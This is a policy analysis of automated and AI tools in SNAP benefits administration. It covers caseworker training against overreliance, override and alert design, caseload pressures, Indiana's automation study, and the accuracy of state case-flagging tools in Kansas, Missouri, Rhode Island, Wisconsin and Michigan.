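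A tool that staff like may not improve their work. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. Examiners used it on real past claims in a test environment, and quality assurance staff graded the results. The examiners rated the tool highly, and the questions were better than those in the original case files. But examiners who worked without AI in the same test did equally well and were just as fast. An agency that relied on a staff survey or a comparison with past work would have judged the tool a success.

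### A half-day exercise with planted errors

The exercise below combines the more promising of these methods. The combination is untested, but parts of it have precedents in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends practicing with deliberately wrong AI advice and making an independent assessment first. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then practiced with a chatbot.

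The exercise takes four hours:

1. **Recalculation (40 minutes).** Trainees calculate two benefits from documents and use the size of a discrepancy to find the missing income.
2. **Known faults (20 minutes).** The trainer shows real examples from the agency's own case reviews.
3. **Practice with feedback (60 minutes).** Trainees work through 12 short cases and get the correct answer after each one. For the first four, the system is right.
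4. **Break (15 minutes).**
5. **Scored test (60 minutes).** Trainees accept or reject the system's output in 24 one-page cases. It is wrong in eight, but they don't know how many.
6. **Review and override practice (45 minutes).** Trainees go over their mistakes and enter overrides in a training copy of the software.

The practice cases begin with correct results because people are most easily misled once they trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experienced caseworkers should therefore take the exercise too.

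The cases should include wrong output, missing alerts and correct output that looks wrong. These examples use the family of three from earlier:

| What the system shows | What the file shows | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit of $509 | Pay stubs dated two weeks apart, entered as "twice a month" | Reject; the benefit is $466 |
| A benefit of $466, with a wage record for a second job | An employer's letter saying the job has ended | Reject; the benefit is $646 |
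| A benefit of $646 and no alerts | Interview notes that mention $500 a month for cleaning, paid in cash | Reject; the benefit is $466 |
| A chatbot answer that allows a medical travel deduction, with an accurate quotation | A parent aged 35 with no disability | Reject; the rule does not apply |
| Monthly pay of $1,720 from the main job | Three $800 pay stubs in one month | Accept; that month had three paydays |

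Trainers can make the chatbot cases harder by using the same question for two different clients. Gosciak and colleagues wrote 770 questions about CalFresh, and for 25 of them the right answer depends on facts such as the client's age or disability.

### Scoring the exercise

The trainer should record both the share of wrong outputs the trainee caught and the share of correct outputs the trainee rejected. The table shows three possible results on the 24-case test.

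| | Trainee A | Trainee B | Trainee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 8) | 2 (25%) | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) |
| Right outputs wrongly rejected (of 16) | 0 (0%) | 6 (38%) | 2 (13%) |
| Correct decisions (of 24) | 18 (75%) | 18 (75%) | 20 (83%) |

Two trainees can both score 75% even though one accepts almost all of the system's results and the other rejects far too many. The first needs practice in comparing results with documents. The second needs to learn what correct results look like, including unusual ones such as those for a month with three paydays. Telling both to "be more careful" could lead the second to reject even more correct results.

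The overall score also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the three trainees then handle 2,000 real cases each, and the system is wrong in 10% of them. If they perform as they did on the test:

- A misses 150 wrong results and rejects no right ones, and so is correct in 92.5% of cases.
- B misses none but wrongly rejects 675 right results, and is correct in 66%.
- C misses 50 and wrongly rejects 225, and is correct in 86%.

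Trainee A now has the highest score, but it is barely better than the 90% that someone would get by accepting every result without reading it.

A missed error can lead to a wrong payment every month until someone finds it. Wrongly rejecting a correct result may only waste the time needed to recheck it, but if the worker replaces it with a wrong figure, the household is paid the wrong amount. The trainer should therefore record what the trainee entered after each rejection, because a trainee who correctly rejects $509 may still enter another wrong figure, such as $530.

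It also helps to have trainees write down their own answers to some cases before they see the system's. If a trainee gives up a correct answer for the system's wrong one, the problem is reliance on the system. If the trainee's own answer was wrong, more training on the rules would probably help more.

A trainee who catches six of the eight wrong outputs could have a true detection rate from about 35% to 97%, so the test is better for deciding what to teach than who can work alone. A class of 12 makes 96 decisions on wrong outputs, enough to show which planted errors most people miss. Repeating a shorter test with new cases after a few months would show whether the skill has lasted.

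## Warnings, override buttons and workload

In the training exercise, trainees have two and a half minutes for each test case and nothing else to do. At work, a caseworker may have hundreds of open tasks, clients waiting and a manager who counts finished cases. Whether the caseworker checks a doubtful result depends partly on how the software presents it, how much effort a correction takes and how much time is left.

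### Warnings shown before payment

A warning is most useful just before the worker authorizes a benefit, when the case data has been entered but no money has gone out. The National Governors Association's *SNAP Payment Accuracy*, which summarizes U.S. Digital Response's work in Arizona, Maryland and North Carolina, recommends a pop-up at that point that lists possible errors in the case.

North Carolina has a narrower warning for one known fault. When county workers updated a household's rent, the eligibility system kept the old rent and added the new one to it. In the earlier example, the family of three pays $1,200 a month for housing. If $900 of that is rent and the rent rises to $950, the benefit should rise from $466 to $481. If the system counted both rents, the shelter deduction would reach its $769 cap and the benefit would be $571, which is $90 a month too much even though the worker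 entered the right figure.

North Carolina analysts found two or three rents recorded for the same household, according to Route Fifty's *Inside North Carolina’s efforts to reduce SNAP payment error rates* (2026). The state closed more than 2,000 erroneous cases and then changed the system. A worker who adds a second shelter deduction now sees a prompt and can either close the old one with a single click or give a reason for keeping both. Workers have used the one-click option over 20,000 times.

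The prompt appears only when the system detects a specific conflict, and the usual fix takes almost no effort. But a single click can remove a genuine expense. If the family pays $500 a month on a mobile home loan and $400 for the lot it stands on, closing the lot entry would cut the benefit by $120 a month. The 20,000 clicks show that workers use the prompt, but not how often the change was correct.

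The state's error rate doesn't show whether the prompt works either. It fell from 10.21% in fiscal year 2024 to a preliminary 7.05% through August 2025, according to Leighs's *Impact of H.R. 1 on SNAP in North Carolina & Implementation Update* (2026), a slide presentation to state legislators. In the same slides, the software changes aimed at common errors are scheduled for December 2025 onward, so the prompt probably came after the rate dropped.

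### Documents and reminders on the same screen

Wages and salaries account for 43% of erroneous SNAP payments, according to U.S. Digital Response figures in Route Fifty's *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates* (2026). Some of these errors happen because the worker reads a pay stub in one window and types the figure into another. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* includes a design that puts the document beside the income field. With this design, a worker could see two pay stubs dated two weeks apart next to a menu set to "twice a month".

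The design is a mockup, and U.S. Digital Response doesn't compare error rates with and without it. The design also can't help with undocumented income, such as pay from a cash job.

Policy reminders can appear on the same screen. U.S. Digital Response's *What can states do now?* advises states to build them into the eligibility system instead of expecting caseworkers to remember emails and memos. In Minnesota, eligibility workers already have an 83-page resource on anticipating income and a 48-page guide to acting on changes, in addition to the policy manuals.

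A reminder should appear only where it applies. For example, a note on medical travel costs should appear only for households with an elderly or disabled member. The wording also has to be correct. North Carolina's health and human services department (NC DHHS) found an inconsistency in its policy manual that could have led to errors in shelter costs, the state's second most common source of payment errors.

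The National Governors Association's summary advises against responding to income errors by demanding more documents, because stricter verification slows cases down, adds work for staff and clients, and can introduce new errors.

### Virginia's mandatory check

Virginia's SNAP Cross Check and Discrepancy Tool, the one that the state introduced with a single video presentation, shows how workers can complete a mandatory check without checking anything. It works as follows:

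1. The worker enters the household's information in the eligibility system.
2. The tool scans the case for combinations that suggest a mistake, such as expenses with no income, a changed job with unchanged income, or a new adult with no income.
3. For each alert, the worker either corrects the case or marks the alert "inapplicable" and types an explanation.
4. The system blocks certification and payment until every alert has a response.
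5. Supervisors can run a report that lists the alerts, the "inapplicable" responses and the explanations.

The tool accepts any text as an explanation, and some workers type "N/A" or "X". One respondent told Thorn and colleagues that workers do this to get off the screen because other clients are waiting. Supervisors seldom use the report, so a worker who types "X" can expect no follow-up.

Workers are right to dismiss many alerts. The tool runs whenever a worker works on a case, not only at certification or recertification. It once cross-checked a case that a worker was closing because the client had died. A worker who updates only the Medicaid part of a joint case must still clear the SNAP alerts. Two respondents also said that the tool sometimes misreads the information entered.

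In such cases, "N/A" is a reasonable answer, but a worker who enters it out of habit will also dismiss correct alerts, such as one warning that a case lists a new job but no new income.

SNAP eligibility workers did not test the tool before its launch, and some respondents said that involving the workers might have revealed these problems earlier. The state also cannot estimate the tool's effect on its payment error rate.

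### What an override should require

The effort an override takes can bias a caseworker's decision. If rejecting a wrong result requires a form and a supervisor's signature while accepting it takes one click, busy workers will accept more wrong results. They will also dismiss more correct warnings if dismissing one takes only two keystrokes.

A short list of reason codes allows an agency to count why workers override, and a text field lets them name the evidence. "Employer's letter of March 3 says the job ended" gives a reviewer something to verify, while "N/A" does not. Useful codes for dismissing a warning might include:

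- the outside record is out of date;
- the alert does not apply to this household;
- the information is already elsewhere in the case;
- the system's rule or calculation appears to be wrong;
- not checked yet.

The last code lets a worker who has clients waiting answer honestly instead of entering "N/A". Choosing it should create a follow-up task with a date, and the agency should not allow it where the possible error is large.

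Supervisor approval makes sense for overrides that change a benefit by a large amount or end it. If every override needs approval, cases will wait in the supervisor's queue while the 30-day deadline approaches, and the supervisor may start approving them without reading them. Workers should not need permission to follow the policy manual when a chatbot contradicts it.

Checking takes time too. Calling an employer might take 15 minutes, and an agency that wants workers to make such calls has to count that time as part of the job.

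### What an override log should show

Virginia's report covers the alerts and the reasons workers gave for dismissing them. To find out whether the dismissals were right, an agency needs a fuller log, with:

- the case, the worker, the date and the time;
- exactly what the system displayed, and which version of the rule or model produced it;
- the worker's response and how long it took;
- the reason code, the evidence and the name of anyone who approved the override;
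- the benefit before and after;
- the result of any later review of the case.

The log must include the results and alerts that workers accepted, because overrides alone do not give an override rate.

The more often the system is wrong, the more likely it is that a worker who never overrides it is accepting wrong alerts. If 10% of alerts are wrong, the chance of seeing 50 alerts without a wrong one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a worker with no overrides in 50 alerts has almost certainly accepted a wrong one. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 36%, and a record of no overrides is weak evidence of a problem until the worker has seen about 150 alerts. An agency can estimate the share of wrong alerts by having someone recheck a random sample.

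Workers can also clear an alert by changing correct data. For example, a worker could respond to an alert about a new adult with no income by entering income that the adult does not have. Reviewers should therefore check corrections as well as dismissals.

Several patterns in the log deserve attention:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all workers dismiss the same alert | The alert is badly designed | Recheck a sample, then fix or remove the alert |
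| One worker never overrides | The worker accepts everything, or has simple cases | Look for cases where a later review found the system wrong |
| One worker dismisses almost every alert | The worker distrusts the tool or misunderstands it | Recheck some dismissals with the worker |
| Many responses within seconds, with identical comments | The worker is clicking through | Look at the workload on those days |
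| Workers dismiss the same alert more often for some groups of households | Staff judge similar evidence differently | Compare files with the same evidence |

A quick response can be right if the worker has just discussed the matter with the client, so agencies should review the cases behind these patterns before considering discipline. Workers can meet a target for override rates without checking anything.

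### Caseloads and speed targets

The average SNAP caseworker at the Massachusetts Department of Transitional Assistance (DTA) handles roughly 1,300 cases, up from 800 to 900 before 2020, according to GBH's *Understaffed DTA faces steep SNAP penalty risks* (2025). A caseworker who works about 1,800 hours a year has 83 minutes a year for each of 1,300 cases, compared with around two hours for each of 850. That time has to cover interviews, documents, phone calls, reported changes and recertification.

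Alerts use up some of that time. A worker who handled each of the 1,300 cases three times a year and saw two alerts each time would see 7,800 alerts. These would take 130 hours at one minute each, or 650 hours at five minutes each, which is more than a third of the working year. Workers with caseloads like these have time for only a few alerts per case, and those need to be right fairly often.

The Massachusetts figures come from a report by the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute, an advocacy group that wants the state to hire about 200 more caseworkers. The group estimates that this would cost about $30 million, compared with about $250 million a year in benefit costs if the state's error rate falls between 8 and 10%. *Advocates urge supplemental funding for Massachusetts SNAP caseworkers* (Kuznitz, 2026) reports that the final state budget provided about $122 million for caseworkers, less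 than the roughly $148 million that the governor and the Senate had sought.

High caseloads probably contribute to errors, but the Massachusetts figures can't show by how much. The state's error rate was 14.1% in fiscal year 2024, and the agency expected about 11% for 2025, when caseloads were still high. The clearest link is through delay. Three-quarters of people who call for a caseworker can't get through, and many of them are trying to report a change that affects their benefit. When an agency acts late on a reported change, it pays a benefit based on old information, and a quality control review of that month may count it as an error (FRAC, 2026).

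Software can make the delay worse. U.S. Digital Response's *Surface potential issues tied to client updates* reports that change reports can look identical to new applications on the worker's screen, so workers often take them for duplicates. In one state, reported changes and periodic reports accounted for 29% of agency-caused error dollars in 2025. Handling them promptly and accurately could have cut the state's payment error rate by more than one percentage point. Its suggested fixes include labeling change reports clearly, detecting those that contain no changes and assigning staff to the backlog. Moving staff can slow new applications, so the agency has to track both the backlog and new applications.

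U.S. Digital Response also found a worker with more than 2,000 assigned tasks, in a state whose eligibility system generates large numbers of them. Some may have been trivial, but at ten minutes each the list would take almost nine weeks of work. A worker with a list that long needs the software to put urgent tasks first.

The National Governors Association's summary lists high productivity expectations among the causes of payment errors. For example, an office might expect 12 cases in a seven-hour day, or 35 minutes each. A worker who spends another ten minutes on each of two alerts per case needs 55 minutes per case and finishes seven or eight a day. A manager who sees only the number of finished cases would rate this worker well below a colleague who types "N/A" and finishes 12. Supervisors could avoid this by allowing time for documented checks and reviewing accuracy results alongside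 case counts.

U.S. Digital Response goes further and calls income errors "a system problem, not a people problem". It bases this on over 60 interviews in three states, observation of caseworkers and analysis of quality control data. This evidence doesn't rule out the gaps in knowledge that training addresses.

Staffing may get worse because the federal share of SNAP administrative costs fell from 50% to 25% in October 2026. Arizona had already dismissed about 160 eligibility specialists in summer 2025. That December, the governor allocated $7.5 million to hire more than 100 workers and pay for overtime. According to FRAC, the agency was still about 60 eligibility workers short of its earlier level in April 2026.

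### Indiana's move from caseworkers to a task queue

Between 2007 and 2009, Indiana changed how caseworkers did their jobs in most of its counties. It had signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract for IBM to process applications and recertifications for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash benefit. About 1,500 of the state social services agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers, though the state still made the final eligibility decisions.

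Previously, each local caseworker had a set of families and guided them through the process in person. Under the new system, workers took tasks from a computerized queue, and clients reached a different person each time they called. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that clients made more mistakes on their forms without consistent guidance, and that staff often treated those mistakes as a refusal to cooperate. Denial notices did not explain what was wrong. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Some call center workers recommended premature denials to make their work look more timely.

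The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009, with 59 of its 92 counties automated, and ended the contract that December.

This partial rollout let Wu and Meyer estimate the system's effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the automated counties with the change in the others over the same months. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because the recession was raising SNAP enrollment everywhere. For example, if enrollment rises from 100 to 102 in automated counties and from 100 to 120 elsewhere, enrollment in the automated counties is 15% lower than it would have been without the system (102 ÷ 120 = 0.85).

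The regression has this form:

log(*enrollment*) = *county* + *month* + *β* × *automated* + *controls* + *error*

The county term controls for lasting differences between counties, and the month term controls for statewide changes such as the recession. *Automated* equals 1 once a county has IBM's system and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the system's average effect. A second version estimates the effect separately for each quarter before and after the change.

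One year after automation, SNAP enrollment was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, TANF enrollment 24% lower and Medicaid enrollment 4% lower.

The method assumes that enrollment in the two groups of counties would have kept moving in parallel without IBM. The counties were not chosen at random, since the rollout began by avoiding the most populous ones, and the automated counties were poorer and more rural. Wu and Meyer left the two largest counties out of the comparison and tested the assumption in several ways:

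- SNAP enrollment in the two groups had followed parallel trends for 18 years before the change.
- Unemployment moved similarly in both groups afterward.
- Social Security, Medicare and school meals, which IBM did not handle, showed no significant drop. Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit for elderly and disabled people, did fall slightly, possibly because fewer people heard about it from a caseworker.
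- Adding border counties in neighboring states to the comparison gave very similar results for SNAP.

The SNAP and TANF estimates are convincing. The Medicaid estimate is less convincing because it is no longer statistically significant when the calculation allows for shocks shared by neighboring counties.

The losses were larger in programs with more paperwork. TANF recipients had to recertify every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically recertified once a year. Even among people who received all three benefits before the change, enrollment over three years fell by 11.5% in TANF, 4.2% in SNAP and almost nothing in Medicaid. This suggests that the difference came from the programs' procedures rather than from who was enrolled in them.

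The study can't separate the effects of the task queue from those of the call centers, the scanned documents or the loss of face-to-face help, so it doesn't show that every task-based office will have the same problems. But an agency that divides a case among several workers should make sure that each can see what the client told the others.

Four years after the automated system ended, Medicaid enrollment in the counties that had used it was still 2% lower than in the others, while TANF enrollment had recovered. People who left SNAP in the automated counties had 7.9% lower earlier incomes and a 5.1% higher rate of disability than people who left it elsewhere.

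Indiana's SNAP overpayment rate fell sharply relative to the national rate after 2008, so some of the people screened out were probably ineligible. But that rate comes from a sample of active cases, so it leaves out eligible families who had lost their benefits.

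## Reviewing risky cases before payment

On-screen warnings leave caseworkers to check their own work. In a pre-certification review, a second person reads the case before the agency pays, so a mistake that the reviewer finds never reaches the household. Most of the evidence on these reviews comes from a December 2025 federal study by Thorn and colleagues. Supervisors in Kansas told them that reading one case in full can take up to an hour. No agency can do that for its whole caseload, so it has to choose which cases to review.

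### The steps of a review

States run these reviews in different ways, but a complete one has six steps:

1. Choose the cases. This happens after the worker has made a preliminary decision. In Wisconsin, the groups of counties that run SNAP set their own criteria and can cap the number of flagged cases. Rhode Island's local offices limit the daily number to what their supervisors can handle.
2. Hold the payment. Wisconsin's software blocks it until the review is over, but Utah's held flagged cases for only 24 hours. Its review team rarely got to a case in that time, so the benefits usually went out unreviewed, and in 2024 the state dropped the hold.
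3. Review the whole case. The reviewer goes back to the pay stubs, the lease and the interview notes, and does not stop at the item that triggered the flag.
4. Correct any errors. The worker or the reviewer does this, and may have to contact the household. Some Wisconsin cases then get another look to confirm the corrections.
5. Release the payment. The federal deadlines still apply while a case waits. When Wisconsin ran its reviews by email, some cases sat in the inbox of someone who was away. Its software now alerts reviewers to cases that have waited too long.
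6. Record the result. The agency needs to know whether the reviewer found an error, how much money it involved, what caused it and how long the case waited. Four of the six states that the researchers studied in depth did not track what became of flagged cases, so they could not tell whether the flags were any good.

The person who reviews cases should not also choose them. Connecticut used to require supervisors to read at least 20 of their workers' cases a month, and the state found that some supervisors were picking easy ones. One respondent said these supervisors were short of time or did not want to cause tension in their unit. Supervisors now choose from a weekly list that shows each case's income, housing costs and benefit amount. They can still depart from the suggested order, and they review the cases after payment.

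### Random choice, simple criteria and machine learning

If reviewers choose cases at random and 8% of cases contain an error, they will read about 12 cases for each error they find. But because every case has the same chance of selection, the results give a fair estimate of how common errors are.

Simple criteria direct reviewers to the kinds of case that have gone wrong before. Wisconsin's first checklist selected households of three or more people with any earnings and a benefit of at least $100. Workers can understand such a rule and point out when it stops making sense. Such rules go out of date, though. Kansas raised the benefit threshold in its checklist from $400 to $600 in 2022 because supervisors were getting too many cases, and by 2025 some staff said the checklist no longer matched the errors they were seeing.

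Agencies often build criteria for flagging cases by looking only at cases with errors, which can mislead them. *Stopping Payment Errors Before They Happen* (Beckerman-Hsu, Baier and Thorn, 2025), a guide that accompanies the federal study, gives the example of a state where errors tend to occur in large households. Many large households will still have correct benefits, so reviewing all of them wastes time. If the state also finds that large households without earnings rarely have errors, it can skip those and flag the rest.

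Machine learning can use many characteristics at once to estimate each case's probability of error. An agency can then review every case above 50%, or above 70% if it is short of reviewers. Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues recommend methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, because the most complicated methods are harder to explain and do not necessarily work better.

A model can also predict the size of an error, which may change the order of review. Suppose it gives one family a 70% chance of the pay-conversion mistake from the earlier example, a $43 monthly error, and another a 30% chance of a missing second job, a $180 monthly error. The first family is more likely to have an error, but ranking by expected error puts the second family first, with $54 a month (0.3 × $180) compared with about $30 (0.7 × $43).

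Whether a state ranks cases by the chance of an error or by the dollars at stake affects which households wait for a review. A Michigan official told legislators that households of one or two people account for the largest number of the state's errors, while bigger households account for its largest dollar errors, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Ranking by dollars would send reviewers mainly to families with children. USDA programs may not discriminate on the basis of parental status, so Beckerman-Hsu and colleagues advise caution with this approach.

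Utah has used machine learning the longest, and its experience is discouraging. The state introduced its tool in 2009 and adjusted it over the years, lowering the monthly earnings that triggered a flag from $800 to $100 and later to any amount. It then told the researchers that it had "discovered that the error-prone cases were less error-prone than others", and it switched to random samples. But Utah gave no figures, and workers' complaints about their performance grades also contributed to the change. The federal study measured accuracy only for three tools that use simple criteria, so it cannot show whether a good model would be more accurate.

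### What Kansas's checklist would have caught

In November 2011, Kansas began using a checklist that sends a case to a supervisor if it meets all of these conditions:

- the household has three or four people;
- the benefit is $400 a month or more;
- earnings or child support, or both, are above $400 a month.

Thorn and colleagues applied these rules to the state's quality control sample from the year before. Official reviewers had already identified which of those cases had payment errors, so the researchers could see which errors the checklist would have flagged.

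| | Payment error | No payment error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 44 | 57 |
| Not flagged | 68 | 834 | 902 |
| Total | 81 | 878 | 959 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with errors that the tool flags: 13 ÷ 81, or 16%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without errors that it leaves unflagged: 834 ÷ 878, or 95%.
- The share of flags that were right is 13 ÷ 57, or 23%.

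The checklist finds more errors than random selection would. It flagged 57 cases, and 13 had errors. Supervisors who read 57 cases at random would expect to find about five, because 8.4% of the whole sample (81 of 959) had one. But most of the flags were wrong. At an hour a case, supervisors would spend more than four hours for each error found, and 44 households with correct benefits would wait unnecessarily.

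The larger problem is that the checklist missed 68 of the 81 errors, which would have gone to payment even if supervisors had corrected every error in the flagged cases. Errors were almost as common among unflagged cases (7.5%) as in the whole sample, so supervisors could learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

Vendors often quote overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool classifies correctly, but this figure would hide the problem. For Kansas it is (13 + 834) ÷ 959, or 88%, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 878 ÷ 959, or 92%.

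The sample contained only 81 errors, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 8% to 24%. The researchers also counted errors too small to affect the official error rate. Before 2016, many states did not follow the federal handbook when they reviewed their samples, so the Kansas reviewers may have missed some errors.

The calculation assumes that workers use the checklist as written. Every Kansas respondent said they use it inconsistently, and some thought that experienced workers take it as a punishment or a sign that managers do not trust them.

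### Missouri and Rhode Island

The researchers repeated the exercise for Missouri and Rhode Island. Missouri flags households with more than $200 in earnings and a benefit of at least $200. Rhode Island flags households that meet any of six conditions: five or more members, earnings above $1,400 a month, unearned income above $1,500, any self-employment income, any rental income, or a benefit above $200.

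| | Kansas | Missouri | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 959 | 869 | 984 |
| Share of all cases with an error | 8.4% | 38.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of cases flagged | 6% | 18% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 16% | 32% | 86% |
| Specificity | 95% | 91% | 6% |
| Share of flags that were right | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| Share of unflagged cases with an error | 7.5% | 31.6% | 67.4% |

Missouri's flags look three times as reliable as Kansas's, but most of that difference comes from the caseload. Errors were far more common in the Missouri sample, so almost any flag there had a better chance of being right. If Kansas's checklist kept its sensitivity and specificity in a caseload where 38.2% of cases had errors, the share of its flags that were right would be:

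(0.16 × 0.382) ÷ (0.16 × 0.382 + 0.05 × 0.618) ≈ 66%

An agency should ask a vendor where it measured the reliability of its flags, because a figure from a state with many errors will be lower in a state with few. The Missouri results are also limited because they use cases from fiscal year 2019, and the tool started in August 2020, after the pandemic had changed the caseload and the rules.

Rhode Island's tool has a sensitivity of 86%, but it flags nine cases in ten, and choosing 90% of cases at random would catch about 90% of the errors. Random choice always gives a sensitivity and a specificity that add up to 100%, so a tool with a lower total is worse than chance. The total is 92% for Rhode Island, 111% for Kansas and 123% for Missouri.

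Rhode Island's tool would have passed 95 cases as low risk, and 64 of them (67%) had errors, compared with 406 of the 889 cases it flagged (46%). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The public data do not list rental income separately, so the real tool may flag a few of the 95, but this is very unlikely to reverse the result.

The $200 benefit condition probably explains much of it. A single person with no income receives the maximum benefit, which is above $200, but there is little to get wrong in such a case. A household that receives too little because a worker counted too much income may fall below $200 and escape the flag. In five of the six states the researchers studied closely, the tool used the benefit amount. Some staff said they included it because errors on large benefits raise the state's error rate more, not because such cases are more likely to be wrong.

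Kansas and Missouri flag a case only when it meets several conditions together, so they flag fewer cases but miss most errors. Rhode Island requires only one condition, so it flags nearly everyone. An agency can test both versions of a rule on its own quality control sample in an afternoon, before any caseworker uses it.

Rhode Island reviews only as many flagged cases as its supervisors have time for, so the tool's effect depends on which ones they reach. The pilot that began in 2024 also had software problems. State staff could not see how the contractor had programmed the software, and they took several months to discover that it wrongly recorded an error on every case marked as needing no further action. One respondent compared learning the sequence of steps to learning a "secret code" in a video game.

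### Minnesota's lower error rate

Flags reduce errors only if reviewers act on them, so Thorn and colleagues also looked for an effect on states' payment error rates. Of the 18 states that had ever used such a tool, only Minnesota had usable data from both before and after it introduced one. Minnesota began using its tool in January 2016 and stopped in 2019.

The researchers compared Minnesota's quarterly error rates with those of Arizona, New York, North Dakota, South Dakota, Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands, none of which had a tool then. They used difference-in-differences, the method Wu and Meyer applied to Indiana's counties. They estimated that the tool lowered Minnesota's error rate by 1.4 percentage points, about 12% of its average rate of 11%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.9 to 1.8 points.

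The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. The comparison relies on one state, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed in Minnesota after January 2016. The data cover only four quarters before the launch, too few to show that Minnesota and the other states had been moving in parallel. USDA also revised its instructions for measuring errors in the same fiscal year, which may have affected some states' figures more than others.

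A simpler test found no effect. The researchers had decided in advance to count eight consecutive quarters below the median as success, and Minnesota had three. Its error rate then rose from 2018, so the estimated "fall" means that the rate was lower than expected from the comparison states. The researchers' further checks suggested that the estimate is biased, and they call the analysis exploratory. It gives some reason to think that reviews can help, but a state should not include a 1.4-point fall in its budget forecast.

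### How much money Wisconsin's reviews corrected

Wisconsin is one of the few states that record what reviewers find. Between April 2022 and December 2024, its tool flagged 18,109 cases, and 4,541 of them (25%) contained at least one error that staff fixed before payment. The state estimates that these corrections prevented about $400,000 in overpayments and $300,000 in underpayments.

The reviews therefore corrected an average of about $39 each ($700,000 ÷ 18,109), or about $154 per case with an error. If a reviewer costs the agency $50 an hour (an assumed figure), a half-hour review costs $25 and an hour-long one $50, so the reviews come close to paying for themselves on these numbers alone.

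The estimate could be too low. If it counts only one month's benefit and the average error would have lasted six months, each review corrected about $232. Thorn and colleagues do not report which period the state used.

Correcting an underpayment increases benefit spending, which reduces the net saving from reviews. Wisconsin's net saving in benefits was about $100,000, or $5.50 per review. A legislature that judged the program by savings would think it nearly worthless, even though paying a household $286 a month when it should receive $466 is a real error.

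The 25% is also an imperfect measure of the criteria. Case errors include slips that do not change the payment, such as a typing mistake in an address, and the flagged cases include every case from new workers who have not yet reached 85% accuracy. Wisconsin's payment error rate had already been below 6% since fiscal year 2019, before the current software existed, and the state no longer requires local agencies to use the software.

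### Arizona's specialist team

Most states assign reviews to supervisors, who have other work. Arizona set up a team from several departments and required candidates to pass a test on SNAP policy to join. U.S. Digital Response, which worked with the state, found the team extremely effective at catching errors before payment, according to its playbook page *Double check cases before final determination*. The entry test addresses the risk that an inexperienced reviewer will approve an inexperienced worker's mistakes.

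U.S. Digital Response compared the team's findings with quality control data and identified further criteria, based on income and benefit amounts, that could catch almost two-thirds of errors. The state could adopt them within days with almost no technical work. But the two-thirds is a projection, and the page does not give the share of cases the team would have to read. Rhode Island's 86% shows that a sensitivity figure means little without that share.

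The new criteria would add to reviewers' workload, so USDR recommends them only alongside a second set that identifies cases the team can skip because they are very unlikely to contain errors. It suggests that agencies track the share of reviews that find an error large enough to count, the average wait in the queue and the share of cases that miss their deadline. A long queue means the team is getting more cases than it can review.

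An agency should also track what happens to people who never reach the review, as Arizona's recent history shows. According to the economist Diane Schanzenbach, no state acted sooner or more forcefully than Arizona to reduce payment errors, and none lost a larger share of its SNAP caseload, which roughly halved between July 2025 and July 2026. Common Dreams' *Drop in SNAP Participation 'Much Faster and Deeper Than Anticipated'* reports that the state's eligibility staff fell from 1,370 to 880 in the year to July 2025. Applicants described phone lines that would not connect and cases closed over a single wrong document.

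Nothing in this account links the drop to the specialist team. Enrollment fell in every state except Alaska, and Schanzenbach found that new work requirements explain only part of the decline. Even so, a review of cases about to be paid cannot catch wrongful denials, and the payment error rate does not count them. Sending only approvals to a second reader gives staff a reason to avoid overpayments but no reason to avoid wrongful denials. An agency could send some denials for the same review.

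### AI case readers and risk scores

In 2025 and 2026, several states bought software marketed as able to read or score far more cases than people can. Much of the recent coverage draws on one investigation, *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*, which CalMatters reporter Rebecca Plevin wrote for Proof News, as Marketplace notes. Blake's Newsweek article relies on it for the prices states paid and for the fact that Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags correct cases. The results quoted for Michigan and Nevada come from a state official and a vendor, and their repetition in several outlets is not independent confirmation.

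Michigan's tool, MiCARA, runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a Senate subcommittee on March 17, 2026 that the department would be able to "scan every single case in a perfect environment" before payment. It had completed 17,500 reviews in three months, about the number of cases sent to Wisconsin's reviewers in almost three years.

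Reports differ on how many case reads the potential payment errors came from. Michigan Public reports that Knezek attributed more than $150,000 in potential errors to about 1,500 case reads, or about $100 each. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500, or less than $9 each. Wisconsin's $39 is between these figures, so the comparison could favor either state. Both accounts describe the errors only as "potential" and give no figure for how many a person confirmed.

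Michigan's official error rate does not yet show whether the tool reduces errors. The rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal year 2024 to 9.89% in 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, but fiscal year 2025 ended in September, apparently before the tool was in use. If the rate now falls, the tool may not be the only cause, because MDHHS, the state department, lists pre-certification reviews alongside refreshed training, redesigned processes and more automation.

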